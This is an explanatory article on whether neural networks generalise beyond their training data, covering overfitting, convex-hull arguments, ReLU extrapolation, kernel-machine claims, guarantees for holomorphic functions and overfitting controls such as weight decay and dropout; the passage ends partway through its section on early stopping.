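# Do Neural Networks Generalise Beyond Their Training Data? The Evidence from Theory, GANs and Game-Playing Systems

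## What counts as going beyond the training data

In machine learning, generalisation is a trained system's success on cases that were not among its training examples. Neural networks, which underlie current image generators, chatbots and game-playing programs, learn from a finite set of examples, and researchers have long argued about how far the results hold beyond it. Much of the argument arises because the word covers several kinds of success, and success of one kind is poor evidence of success of another. A spam filter generalises when it catches next week's spam, a walking robot when it keeps its balance on a floor more slippery than any in its training, and a chess program when it beats every player whose games it learned from.

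### How a network learns from examples

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and outputs others, such as the probability that the photograph shows a cat. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds further adjustable numbers, and applies a simple non-linear function to the result, most often one that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) writes the whole network as f_θ, where θ stands for all the adjustable numbers, and accepts that such a network is, taken literally, a sophisticated curve fitter.

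A neural network gives an output for every possible input of the right size. For example, a cat classifier for greyscale pictures of 28 by 28 pixels returns a probability for any list of 784 numbers, including static that no camera would produce. The dispute is about whether the outputs are right for inputs unlike the training data.

Training sets the weights. A loss function scores how wrong the outputs are; for numerical predictions the usual choice is the squared error, (prediction − true value)². Gradient descent then lowers the loss in small steps. At each step the computer works out how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly (the list of these slopes is the gradient) and shifts all the weights a little way in the direction that reduces it:

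θ_new = θ_old − η × (gradient of the loss at θ_old)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) notes that if η is small enough, the steps are certain to lower the loss on the training set. Most practitioners use a variant, stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small random batch of examples. *Is deep learning a useful tool for the pure mathematician?* (2023) explains that they do this because running an enormous data set through the network at every step takes too much computation. Both methods use only the training examples.

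Researchers hold data back to measure how well the network does on examples it was not trained on. They fit the weights on a training set, use a validation set to choose between versions of the model (how many layers, how long to train), and keep a test set for one final measurement. The training error is the average loss over the training examples. The generalisation error is the expected loss on a new example from the same source, and the test error estimates it.

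The estimate can easily become too low if the test data are also used to choose the model. Boston University's course notes *Generalization* include a simulation of an analyst who tries up to fifty variants of a model on the same six test points and reports the lowest error. After about five variants, the chosen model's true error stops improving, but the reported error keeps falling. By twenty variants, the reported error is below the level of noise in the data, which no real model can beat.

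The same notes have a small example of overfitting, which is the fitting of peculiarities of the training examples, so that error on new examples is much higher than on the training set. Take ten evenly spaced points between x = 0 and x = 1, and at each one record the height of a sine wave, sin(2πx), plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. Then fit two polynomials to the ten readings. A cubic has four adjustable coefficients and misses most of the readings slightly. A polynomial of degree nine has ten coefficients, one for each reading, and passes through them all. Now take ten new noisy readings at the same positions as test data. Averaged over the noise, the mean squared errors work out like this:

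| Curve | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Cubic | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Degree nine | 0 | 0.08 |
| The true sine wave | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The degree-nine curve has fitted the noise in the first set of readings, so its error on the second set includes both the old noise and the new. This is also a simple case of memorisation, which means storing training examples or their labels so that a system can reproduce them. Anyone choosing by training error alone would have picked this curve as the best of the three.

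### Three meanings of the word

The cubic's modest test error is an example of same-source generalisation, which means being right about new examples drawn from the same source as the training examples. The standard theory covers only this kind of generalisation. *Generalization*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, warns that if the source changes between training and testing, we can conclude nothing about the error without a further assumption about how the two sources are related.

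Out-of-distribution generalisation means being right about inputs whose range, kind or combination the training source did not produce. The cubic fails badly on such inputs. Its average value is about 16 at x = 1.5 and about 63 at x = 2, while the sine wave is at 0 in both places. Nothing in the table indicates this failure. A cubic is not a neural network, but networks can show the same gap between performance inside and outside the training distribution. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) compares agents that learn by trial and error in simulated tasks. In one control task, an agent succeeded in 95% of the trials classed as interpolation and 39% of those classed as extrapolation, and the lower figure varied a good deal between training runs.

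The remaining meaning is surpassing the data, which is producing results that are better than everything in the training examples or absent from them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) give a clear example in *Transcendence*. They trained networks to predict the next character in written records of human chess games from the website Lichess, using only games by players up to a maximum rating. The networks received no rules, no view of the board and no ratings. One network trained only on players rated up to 1000, and another trained only on players rated up to 1300, both played at a level of about 1500.

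A network can outperform the players it learned from by always choosing the most probable move. Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the right move and the other 60% split evenly among six different mistakes. A network that has learned these proportions and samples from them will be right 40% of the time, the same as the players. If it always plays the most probable move instead, it will be right every time, because only 10% of players make each mistake. Zhang and colleagues prove, in an idealised setting, that a network can beat its best contributor through this kind of implicit majority vote, but never by sampling from the learned proportions. The vote needs contributors who make different errors. A third network, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not exceed that rating, and Zhang and colleagues connect the failure to a lack of diversity in its data.

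A network can outplay everyone it learned from while only predicting chess moves, which is what its training data contained. Its rating is no reason to expect that it could play anything else. Conversely, a curve that continued the sine wave correctly to x = 2 would generalise out of distribution but produce nothing that isn't already in a school textbook.

Older writing on the subject mostly uses the terms interpolation, which means predicting between the training examples, and extrapolation, which means predicting outside them. Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, treats these as the two kinds of generalisation and argues that networks need test data similar to their training data. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, examine a strict geometric version of the distinction, which draws the line at the convex hull, the smallest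 convex region that contains all the training points. Chollet (2017), in *The limitations of deep learning*, instead contrasts "local" generalisation, which stays very close to past data, with the "extreme" generalisation that humans are capable of. Chollet also predicted that deep learning would be unable to program, however much data it received. Coding models have since refuted that prediction, but the distinction between local and extreme generalisation can still be valid.

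With so many vocabularies in use, people easily misunderstand one another. Freeborn describes the quarrels over memorising versus generalising, and interpolating versus extrapolating, as proxies for a deeper dispute about understanding, in which opponents largely talk past each other. In a 2025 interview, for example, Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward), told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that "gradient descent will not make you generalize well". This puzzled Patel, because language models had gone from failing at basic arithmetic to solving Mathematical Olympiad-type problems, and he wondered whether the two of them were using the term differently. They were, because Patel meant success across a widening class of problems, while Sutton meant the influence that training in one situation has on behaviour in others. Sutton wanted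 a reason, within the algorithm, for it to settle on a solution that carries over when several solutions fit the data equally well.

### An argument on LessWrong

*The Extrapolation Problem*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, states the sceptical case bluntly. It treats the training data as points in a space. The points occupy a bounded region, the "interpolation zone", and everything outside it is the "extrapolation zone". In one figure, a network's output follows a curve closely inside the first zone and breaks down in the second, although the author says a person would see the pattern at once.

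The author then argues that today's networks cannot extrapolate, and that adding data never teaches an algorithm to extrapolate because it only widens the interpolation zone. Problems that require extrapolation would therefore stay out of reach until somebody changes the algorithm. The author's candidate for a new algorithm is the neural ordinary differential equation, which replaces a stack of layers with a continuous process. The author also predicts that no successor of the language model GPT-3 will ever design a transistor from pre-1930 texts.

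One commenter objected that networks are universal approximators, meaning that a large enough network with the right weights can imitate any function, including one that extrapolates correctly. The same commenter conceded that the right weights might exist without any training method being able to find them. Another replied that universal approximation theorems apply to a bounded region and a function already given, whereas extrapolating requires guessing which of many functions produced the data. That reply seems right. The cubic and the degree-nine polynomial both follow the ten readings, and a theorem about what polynomials can represent gives no basis for choosing between them at x = 2.

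The better reply was about priors, the expectations held before the data arrive. The commenter proposed a Bayesian account in which one starts with a good prior over the patterns one is likely to meet, updates it on the observations, and generates predictions from the result. A network can carry out each of these steps. The post's author asked whether the claim was that large networks have good priors or that they can learn them. The commenter answered that they can learn them from pretraining, the long first phase of training on broad data. The commenter's evidence was that transformers compete with older image networks on images despite lacking those networks' built-in preference for relating neighbouring pixels.

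A further comment suggested that people continue a sine wave or a spiral correctly because they have seen sines and spirals before. If so, the human advantage in the figure is partly a matter of training data, and widening the zone may be what learning to extrapolate looks like from outside. This does not refute the sceptic. *The data black hole at the center of AI*, a more recent essay, makes the related complaint that recent progress owes more to wider and better data than to learning more from each example. The remaining dispute is about whether expectations learned on some kinds of problem carry over to a kind the data lacked, which is an empirical question.

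The same commenter brought up AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned chess and Go through self-play, meaning games against itself, without any human games. Its data efficiency is infinite if only outside data counts, but unremarkable if the millions of practice games it generated count too. If a system can generate its own examples, the warning that more data "only" widens the zone is much weaker, although a sceptic may reply that the finished network still operates inside a zone, one made from the system's own examples. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* separates the trained network from the learning algorithm. A network trained on chess transfers badly to Go, but the algorithm that produced it can master both games if it trains afresh on each.

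### Why GANs and AlphaGo became the standard examples

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) and game-playing systems recur in these arguments because both produce outputs that nobody supplied. A GAN consists of two networks that improve by competing with each other. The generator turns random numbers into, for example, a picture of a face, and the discriminator tries to tell such pictures from real photographs. The faces can be convincing and belong to no living person. Optimists see this as clearly more than retrieval. Sceptics reply that training rewards resemblance to the photographs, so a new face may be a blend of old ones or a near copy of one of them. Both sides tend to overlook that a GAN that worked perfectly would draw fresh samples from the same source as its training set. This is same-source generalisation, and it does not settle whether GANs generalise in the other senses.

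AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, learned from human games and then from self-play. In 2016 it beat the champion Lee Sedol, helped by the thirty-seventh move of one game, which observers first took for a mistake. David Silver of DeepMind told MIT Technology Review that the move was creative and lay outside the way of playing that humans had worked out over thousands of years. Demis Hassabis, who leads DeepMind, is more reserved. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he grants that AlphaGo found a great new strategy but asks whether an AI system could invent a game as elegant as Go. According to *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated* (Budd and Scarfe, 2026), Hassabis sorts creativity in AI into interpolation, extrapolation and invention. These views are compatible, since the move may surpass the human games in the training set and still come from a program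 that has only ever played on one board, by one set of rules.

### What each kind of evidence could show

A theorem can settle the question without experiments for every network that meets its assumptions, but those assumptions often describe networks simpler than the ones in use. Experiments with overfitting controls, such as penalties on large weights or more varied training data, usually compare training error with test error, so they measure same-source generalisation unless the test data come from a different source. Deliberately changing the test data tests out-of-distribution generalisation, but only for the change the experimenter chose.

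Researchers can search an image generator's training set for the nearest match to a generated image. A near-identical match is strong evidence of copying, but the lack of one is weaker evidence of novelty because it depends on how they measure similarity. In Go and chess, researchers can measure performance by results. A program that beats the strongest humans has surpassed the human games it learned from, whether or not its play is creative. But wins against sensible opponents do not show how well the program would play in positions that such opponents never reach. Unfamiliar games can show whether skill carries over, provided that the testers know what the system has already encountered and how much the software around it contributes.

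Discoveries are the most direct evidence on whether a model has gone beyond its training data, because other people can check them. A proof, for example, is right or wrong regardless of where it came from. It is harder to show that the training text contained nothing close to the result. Sutton raised this difficulty when Patel brought up the Olympiad problems, saying that the models have taken in so much that nobody really knows what information they had beforehand.

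## What mathematics says about predictions outside the data

An input can be said to lie outside the training data when it is outside the convex hull of the training points. With one input variable, the hull is the interval from the smallest training point to the largest, so a new point is inside it if there are training points on both sides. With two variables, the hull is a polygon. With hundreds of variables, few new points fall inside the hull, because a point inside it must have training points beyond it in every direction.

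Suppose that 1,000 training points and one new point are drawn from the same distribution, and that each has 1,000 independent coordinates. On each coordinate, the new point lies between the smallest and largest training values with probability 999/1001. The probability that it does so on all 1,000 is (999/1001)^1000, or about 14%. Even then it may lie outside the convex hull of the training points, because a point in the hull must lie within the training range along every direction, not only along the coordinate axes.

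### The dispute about the convex hull

Balestriero and colleagues used this geometry to argue against the belief that networks succeed by interpolating. They relied on a theorem about points drawn evenly from a ball in d dimensions. As they state it, as d grows, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull if there are fewer than 2^(d/2)/d training points, and inside it if there are more. For d = 100, the threshold is 2^50/100, or about 11 trillion points. Even a greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 dimensions.

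Bárány and Füredi (1988), in *On the shape of the convex hull of random points*, proved the original theorem about a slightly different question, which is when every one of n random points is a corner of the hull. They showed that this goes from nearly certain to nearly impossible at around 2^(d/2) points. When every point is a corner, none lies inside the hull of the others, so a new point falls outside. Past the threshold, some point lies inside the hull of the rest, but a typical new point may still lie outside.

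Bonnet, Chasapis and colleagues (2018), in *Threshold phenomena for high-dimensional random polytopes*, calculated how many points it takes for the hull to fill the ball, so that a typical new point falls inside. The answer is about d^((d+1)/2). This formula is exact only in the limit of many dimensions, but at d = 100 it gives roughly 10^101 points instead of 11 trillion. For points from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, the number is about e^(d/2), or 5 × 10^21 at d = 100. The correction therefore strengthens the argument against interpolation.

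Photographs are not random points, however, and a network might bring them inside the hull by representing them with more useful features than pixels. Balestriero and colleagues tested this with ResNet-18, an image classifier that turns each picture into 512 numbers, called its embedding, before assigning a label. They picked 10, 20 or 30 of those numbers at random and counted the test pictures that fell inside the hull of the training pictures. For comparison, they did the same with random mixtures of the pixel values. The data sets were MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (small colour photographs) and ImageNet (larger photographs).

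| Data set | Description of the pictures | 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 30 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Random mixtures of pixels | 83% | 12% | 0% |
| MNIST | Trained network | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | Random mixtures of pixels | 89% | 41% | 15% |
| CIFAR | Trained network | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | Random mixtures of pixels | 81% | 48% | 22% |
| ImageNet | Trained network | 90% | 26% | 1% |

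With 30 of the 512 numbers, hardly any test pictures are inside. On CIFAR and ImageNet, fewer are inside with the trained network's description than with random mixtures.

Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, measured how far test pictures lie from the convex hull of the training pictures. Every MNIST and CIFAR-10 test picture was outside the hull, and for CIFAR-10 this was still true in a late, 64-number layer of a trained network. But they were not very far outside. The most distant CIFAR-10 picture was about 3,500 units from the hull in pixel space, while two training pictures are 4,838 units apart on average and the hull is 13,621 units across.

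The reply to these findings is that whether a new point lies outside the training data depends on the choice of coordinates. If the training points are scattered around a circle, a new point on the circle always lies outside their hull, because a straight line between two points on a circle passes through its interior. But if each point is described by its angle, the new point lies between two of the training points.

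Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, looked for coordinates of this sort in small classifiers for MNIST and CIFAR-10. The last hidden layer of each classifier had 128 units. Bonnasse-Gahot compressed their activity with an autoencoder, a network that squeezes its input through a narrow layer and then rebuilds it, and fed the rebuilt activity back to the classifier. Four to eight numbers in the narrow layer were enough to preserve the classifier's accuracy. In this compressed space, most test pictures lay inside the hull of the training pictures. But being inside the hull was a poor predictor of accuracy, and nearness to training pictures was a better one, especially in the best networks.

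A network that labels new photographs correctly is not interpolating between training photographs in the space of pixels, so the claim that networks only interpolate is false if it refers to pixels. The network may well be interpolating in coordinates that it has learned. But the same picture can be outside the convex hull of the training photographs in one set of coordinates and inside it in another, so we cannot use its position relative to the hull to predict whether the network will label it correctly.

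All these test pictures come from the same source as the training pictures, so the dispute is about how to describe generalisation to new data from the same source. Yousefzadeh separates moderate extrapolation within the scope of the training set from extrapolation beyond that scope, where a network trained on CIFAR-10 may confidently label a handwritten digit as a cat.

A further distinction, based on the affine hull, is more useful for predicting failure. The affine hull of a set of points is the smallest flat space that contains them, such as the whole line for points along a line or the whole plane for points in a plane. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) uses "extrapolation" only for points outside the convex hull but within the affine hull, and "hyperpolation" for points outside the affine hull. For example, if a model of house prices is fitted only to single-storey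 houses, predicting the price of a single-storey house larger than any in the data is extrapolation, and the model can continue a trend in size. Predicting the price of a two-storey house is hyperpolation, and the data contain no trend in the number of storeys to continue.

### Many functions fit the same data

Even where the data do contain a trend, they do not determine how it continues. Take any function f that passes exactly through n training points with inputs x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, and add a term to it:

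f(x) + c × (x − x₁)(x − x₂)…(x − xₙ)

At every training input, one of the brackets is zero, so the new function fits the data as well as f does, whatever the value of c. At any other input, choosing a suitable c can produce any desired prediction. The data alone therefore cannot determine which of these functions a neural network learns. That also depends on its inductive bias, which is the tendency of an architecture and training method to produce some functions rather than others that fit the data equally well.

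It is tempting to think that a preference for smooth functions would be enough. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, give a counterexample with two very smooth functions. One is the sine, and the other is its Taylor polynomial of degree nine:

x − x³/3! + x⁵/5! − x⁷/7! + x⁹/9!

Between −π and π, the sine and the polynomial never differ by more than 0.007. The sine is 0 at both 2π and 3π, but the polynomial is about 12 at 2π and about 796 at 3π.

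Aguilar and colleagues also prove a limit on every method of telling two such candidates apart from noisy readings. Let ε be the typical gap between the candidates on the training range (its root mean square), σ the standard deviation of the noise, and n the number of readings. Then for at least one of the candidates, the method picks correctly with a probability of at most

Φ(√n × ε / 2σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which is one half at zero and rises towards one. For the sine and its polynomial, ε is about 0.0015, so with 100 readings and noise of 0.2 the limit is about 51%, hardly better than a coin toss. The theorem covers choosing by validation error, as long as the validation data come from the same range. More readings raise the limit, but a Taylor polynomial of higher degree lowers it again because it stays closer to the sine.

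The universal approximation theorem, which came up in the LessWrong argument, applies to a bounded region. If that region runs from −3π to 3π, and so includes the test range, the theorem guarantees that some network follows the sine as closely as one likes and that another follows the polynomial just as closely. It does not establish which of them, if either, gradient descent will reach from examples between −π and π.

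Aguilar and colleagues then trained two identical networks, each with five hidden layers of 256 units, on noiseless values of sin x for x between −π and π, and tested them for x between π and 3π. One network received x, and the other received the pair (sin x, cos x), known as Fourier coordinates. Both had an error of 0.3% on the training range, measured as the average miss relative to the average size of the sine. Outside that range, the error was 155.9% for the network that received x and 0.3% for the one that received the pair.

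The network succeeds because x and x + 2π produce the same pair of Fourier coordinates, so every test input coincides with one from the training range. Out-of-distribution generalisation in x becomes same-source generalisation in the new coordinates. But the experimenters supplied the fact that the function repeats, and one of the two coordinates is already the correct output. If the polynomial had been the true function, the successful network would have had an error of 99.8%.

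Pretraining can also supply such a fact. Aguilar and colleagues gave the sine to TimesFM, a forecasting model pretrained on other time series, without adjusting its weights or telling it that the curve repeats. Its continuation had an error of 8.9%. When they gave it values of the polynomial instead, it still continued them nearly as a sine, with an error of 99.8%. The sine result supports the LessWrong commenter who argued that networks can learn good expectations from pretraining, but the polynomial result shows that a learned expectation can be as wrong as a built-in one when the new case does not fit it.

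Good coordinates do not always make predictions outside the data accurate. Between 1 and 2, the functions x² and 4^(x−1) are close together and equal at both ends, but at x = 10 the first is 100 and the second is 262,144. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, x² becomes a straight line. In another test by Aguilar and colleagues, an ordinary straight-line fit in those coordinates, using noisy values of x² between 1 and 2, had an error of 3.2% between 2 and 10, compared with 83.3% for a neural network in the same coordinates. The straight-line fit could only produce functions of the same kind as x², while the network's curve could also level off, bend or rise.

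### What trained networks compute far from their data

The inductive bias of a plain network is partly visible in its architecture. The usual non-linear function, which turns negative numbers into zero, is called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. In a network with one input and one hidden layer, each ReLU puts at most one bend in the output, at the point where it switches on or off. Between bends, the output is a straight line. A finite network has finitely many bends, so the output is also a straight line beyond the last bend in either direction.

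Suppose such a network fits f(x) = x² on the range from −3 to 3. The slope of x² at x = 3 is 6. If the last piece has this slope and the correct value of 9 at x = 3, the prediction at x = 10 is 9 + 6 × 7 = 51, while the true value is 100. The error for x above 3 is (x − 3)², so at x = 100 the network predicts 591 instead of 10,000. In practice the last piece will often have a slope slightly below 6, because it has to fit a stretch of the curve leading up to x = 3, and then the error is larger.

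More data from the same range does not fix this. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) fitted x² with networks of twelve ReLUs and raised the number of training points from 5 to 150. The error inside the range fell from 0.399 to 0.052, mainly because training placed the bends better, but the networks still had at most twelve bends.

A ReLU network's construction guarantees that its output eventually becomes linear along any straight path outwards from the origin. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved a stronger result about how soon this happens after training. In a trained network with one hidden layer of ReLUs, the slope of the output along such a path approaches a constant, and the remaining deviation shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the distance from the origin. The constant can differ between directions. The proof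 assumes an infinitely wide network and infinitely small steps of gradient descent. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, the outputs became almost perfectly linear as soon as the inputs left the training range, with a straight line accounting for more than 99% of the variation.

The networks accordingly failed to extrapolate quadratic functions, cosines and square roots. But Xu and colleagues also proved that if the true function is linear and the training data cover every direction from the origin, the network converges to that function at any distance as the amount of data grows. Even with linear functions, errors outside the training data were much larger when they kept one input constant during training or gave some inputs only negative values. They point out that a picture collection has the same gap in coverage if camels appear only in deserts.

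This suggests that networks could extrapolate on harder problems if the non-linear part of the solution were built into the architecture, leaving only a linear part to learn. For example, to find the shortest route through a road network, one can calculate the distance to a town by adding each neighbouring town's distance to the length of the connecting road, then taking the minimum of these sums. If the architecture takes the minimum, the network only has to learn the addition, which is linear. Here again, the bias comes from people who understand the problem. Xu and colleagues found that graph neural networks designed this way, and trained on suitable data, predict well on graphs with sizes, structures and edge lengths absent from training.

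Rocha and colleagues warn against applying the theorem to units other than ReLUs. In their measurements, a network of GELUs, a smooth variant of the ReLU, diverged from the true function on both sides of the data, even though a single GELU rises on one side and flattens on the other. A tanh unit levels off at both ends, so a network of tanh units does too, as the network that received x did in the sine experiment.

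*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports a different pattern in large networks for images and text. As inputs became less like the training data, the predictions drifted towards a constant, which was close to the best guess one could make without looking at the input. For a classifier, that guess gives each label a probability equal to its share of the training examples. Kang and colleagues found the drift on eight data sets, with changes such as added noise and photographs replaced by sketches. They measured how unfamiliar the new inputs were by how easily a small trained model could tell them from the old ones. The drift had exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which people construct to make a network fail.

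Their explanation is that training tunes each layer to a few patterns that are common in the data. An unfamiliar input matches these patterns poorly, so its signal weakens as it passes through the layers. The output then depends mostly on the constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. When Kang and colleagues set the signal in a late layer to zero, the output was indeed close to the best constant guess.

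A straight line that rises without limit and a drift towards a constant look incompatible, but both can hold in the same network. Take a ReLU network whose only added constant is a number b at the very end, as in part of the theory of Kang and colleagues. Its output at distance t from the origin is exactly

b + t × s

where s depends only on the direction. The straight line of Xu and colleagues is visible in the formula. The finding of Kang and colleagues is that s tends to be small in unfamiliar directions. Their theory keeps all inputs within distance 1 of the origin, and real pictures are bounded as well, because a pixel has a maximum brightness. If b is 0.5 and s is 0.01, the output is 0.51 at distance 1, which is nearly the constant, but 10.5 at distance 1,000. Xu and colleagues describe what happens when a familiar or unfamiliar input grows without limit, and Kang and colleagues describe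 what happens when its kind changes while its size does not.

Both behaviours give right answers only if the true function is a straight line or a constant outside the training data. But a drift towards a constant can make mistakes less harmful. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict the reward for choosing each label, with +1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common labels, the expected reward for a blind choice is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5. This is worse than 0, so a network that predicts the best constant for each option will abstain. As pictures became noisier, the networks abstained more often, while an ordinary classifier trained only to pick the right label never abstained.

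### The claim that networks are kernel machines

A more sweeping argument tries to derive the limits of networks from gradient descent itself. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, concludes that deep networks are effectively kernel machines, which store training examples and compare new inputs with them. A kernel machine makes predictions with the formula

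y(x) = a₁K(x, x₁) + a₂K(x, x₂) + … + aₙK(x, xₙ) + b

The kernel K measures the similarity between the new input x and each stored example, and the numbers a and b come from training.

The derivation tracks how each training example affects each prediction. In one step of gradient descent, an example xᵢ moves every weight by an amount proportional to the slope of the network's output at xᵢ with respect to that weight. This also changes the output at any other input x, by an amount that depends on the product of the slopes at x and xᵢ, summed over all the weights. The sum is large when changing the same weights strongly moves both outputs in the same direction. Adding it up over all of training gives the similarity measure, which Domingos calls the path kernel. The final output at x is the output before training plus a contribution from each training example, weighted by this similarity. The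 formula is exact in the limit of infinitely small steps.

According to Domingos, this explains why networks often seem to replay training examples and why their performance can collapse as inputs move away from the data. He also infers that deep learning may only select from features that the architecture fixes in advance, rather than discover new representations.

The formula is correct, but, as Domingos acknowledges in a remark, the numbers a and b depend on the new input x, whereas in an ordinary kernel machine they are the same for every input. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, find this dependence hard to interpret. They point out that the rate at which the network's output changes at each moment of training exactly matches a kernel machine, but the finished network does not. They also extend the formula to training steps of ordinary size, with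 an error that depends on the squares of the learning rates.

Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, extend it further, to the average output of networks trained with random batches and with popular variants of gradient descent such as Adam. Their assumptions exclude ReLUs. They also stress that the kernel changes during training, depending on the data, and that ordinary networks far outperform the fixed kernels of their untrained versions. This weakens the claim that networks do not learn representations, because a similarity measure that adapts to the data can itself be a learned representation.

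A more basic objection is that a kernel machine can extrapolate correctly. Suppose the model is y = wx, with the single weight w starting at zero, and the only training example is the input 1 with the correct output 2. The slope of the output with respect to w is x, and the similarity between two inputs is the product of their slopes, so the similarity between 10 and 1 is 10 × 1 = 10, while the similarity of 1 to itself is 1. Every training step therefore raises the prediction at 10 by ten times as much as the prediction at 1, which means the example has more influence on the distant input than on its own. Training ends with a prediction of 2 at x = 1 and 20 at x = 10, which is correct if the true rule is y = 2x.

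Likewise, networks can extrapolate even if every network is approximately a kernel machine. The proof of Xu and colleagues' theorem on linear functions treats the network as a kernel method and still shows that its predictions can be correct at any distance from the training data. Domingos also notes that inputs far apart can be similar in the sense of the path kernel, as all the peaks of a sine wave are. Whether a network extrapolates therefore depends on which inputs its kernel treats as similar, which is again a question of inductive bias.

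The experiments of Courtois and colleagues fit this reading. On simple problems, their networks found the underlying function and solved the task perfectly. On a harder problem, recovering a shape from its boundary, the networks failed on examples too different from the training set. The formula applies to both the successes and the failures, so it cannot by itself explain why the networks failed on the harder problem.

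### Guarantees for sufficiently regular functions

The arguments so far show that extrapolation requires assumptions. Older guarantees typically bound the error on new data by the error on the training source plus a penalty for the distance between the two sources. More training data reduce the first term but not the penalty, so these guarantees are useful only when the shift is small. In *Into the Danger Zone*, Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026) assume that the function belongs to a certain class of very regular functions, and prove that the error then shrinks to zero as the training data grow, even when all the test inputs lie outside the training range.

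The functions are holomorphic, meaning they extend smoothly to complex numbers and have a convergent power series around every point. Solutions of many differential equations in science and engineering depend on their parameters in this way. Two holomorphic functions that nearly match on one range can still differ greatly outside it, as the sine and its Taylor polynomial do, so the theorem requires a limit on how fast small errors can grow.

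Polynomials show how errors can grow outside the data. If a polynomial of degree nine stays within 0.001 of zero between −1 and 1, it can reach at most 0.256 at x = 1.25, but about 3,900 at x = 3. A fit that is slightly wrong inside the range may therefore be moderately wrong just outside it and very wrong further out. If the target is regular enough, however, adding data shrinks the error inside the range faster than this growth can magnify it.

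In the theorem, every training input lies between −1 and 1, and the test inputs may lie anywhere between −ω and ω, where ω is greater than 1. The condition for this enlarged range is

(ζ^(2/p − 1) − 1) × B < ε, with ζ = ω + √(ω² − 1)

Here B is the sum of a measure of irregularity over all the inputs, and ε measures how far the function extends into the complex numbers. The number p, between 0 and 1, sets the speed of learning, with the error falling roughly as m^(1 − 1/p) for m training examples. For a range enlarged by a quarter, ω = 1.25 and ζ = 2. The condition is then 3B < ε if the error is to fall as 1/√m (p = 2/3), and it tightens to 7B < ε if the error is to fall as 1/m (p = 1/2). The irregularity must also decline quickly enough from the first inputs to the later ones. If it declines very fast, the test range for the later inputs can be many times wider than the training range.

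The guarantee holds for any test data within the enlarged range, and Adcock and colleagues prove it for tanh networks as well as for polynomials. But for networks, it covers only the one with the lowest training loss in a family specially constructed to imitate polynomials. It does not establish that gradient descent would find this network, or that an ordinary network would do as well. The sine is holomorphic everywhere, yet the ordinary tanh network that received x had an error of 155.9% on it.

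Some ordinary networks show the predicted behaviour. Adcock and colleagues trained one network on a standard formula for the weight of an aircraft wing and another on solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. Both networks' error on test data far from the training source kept falling as the training set grew, though more slowly than their error on data from the training source.

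Rocha and colleagues argue that a model can generalise outside its training distribution only if it computes a representation with the same structure as the process that generated the data. Otherwise, they argue, it is an approximation valid only where the data were. That condition seems too strict for predictions a limited distance outside the data. The networks in the theorem only approximate their targets, yet their errors outside the training range become as small as one likes with enough data. But no finite polynomial or plain ReLU network can continue a sine forever, and for predictions at any distance, something like their condition does seem necessary.

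## What overfitting controls do and do not achieve

Most people who train a network do not know enough about the true function to use a guarantee of this kind, so they rely on overfitting controls, which lower the error on new data from the training source. These controls help much less when the source changes, and some can increase the error.

### How the controls work

Weight decay adds a penalty for large weights to the loss:

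penalised loss = training loss + λ × (θ₁² + θ₂² + …)

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The slope of λθ² is 2λθ, so a step of gradient descent becomes

θ_new = (1 − 2ηλ) × θ_old − η × (gradient of the training loss at θ_old)

An L2 penalty, λ‖w‖², shrinks every weight a little at each step unless fitting the data pushes it back up. With a learning rate of η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, a weight that does not affect the training loss shrinks by about 63% in 50,000 steps. Fitting noise usually takes large weights, because the output has to change sharply between neighbouring inputs, so the penalty discourages it.

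Penalising large weights favours smaller ones even when the correct rule needs a larger weight. Suppose the earlier model y = wx is trained only on the input 1, with the correct output 2. With squared error and λ = 0.1, the best weight is 2/1.1, or about 1.82, instead of 2. The prediction is wrong by 0.18 at the training input and by 1.8 at x = 10.

Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each training step. If the dropout probability is 0.5, a unit whose output is 3 passes on 0 half the time and 6 the other half, so its average stays at 3. After training, all the units stay on. Since any unit may be missing at any step, the network cannot depend on a fragile combination of units that identifies one training picture.

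Early stopping ends training before the network has fitted the training set completely. The practitioner measures the validation error after each epoch (one pass through the training set) and keeps the weights from the epoch with the lowest error.

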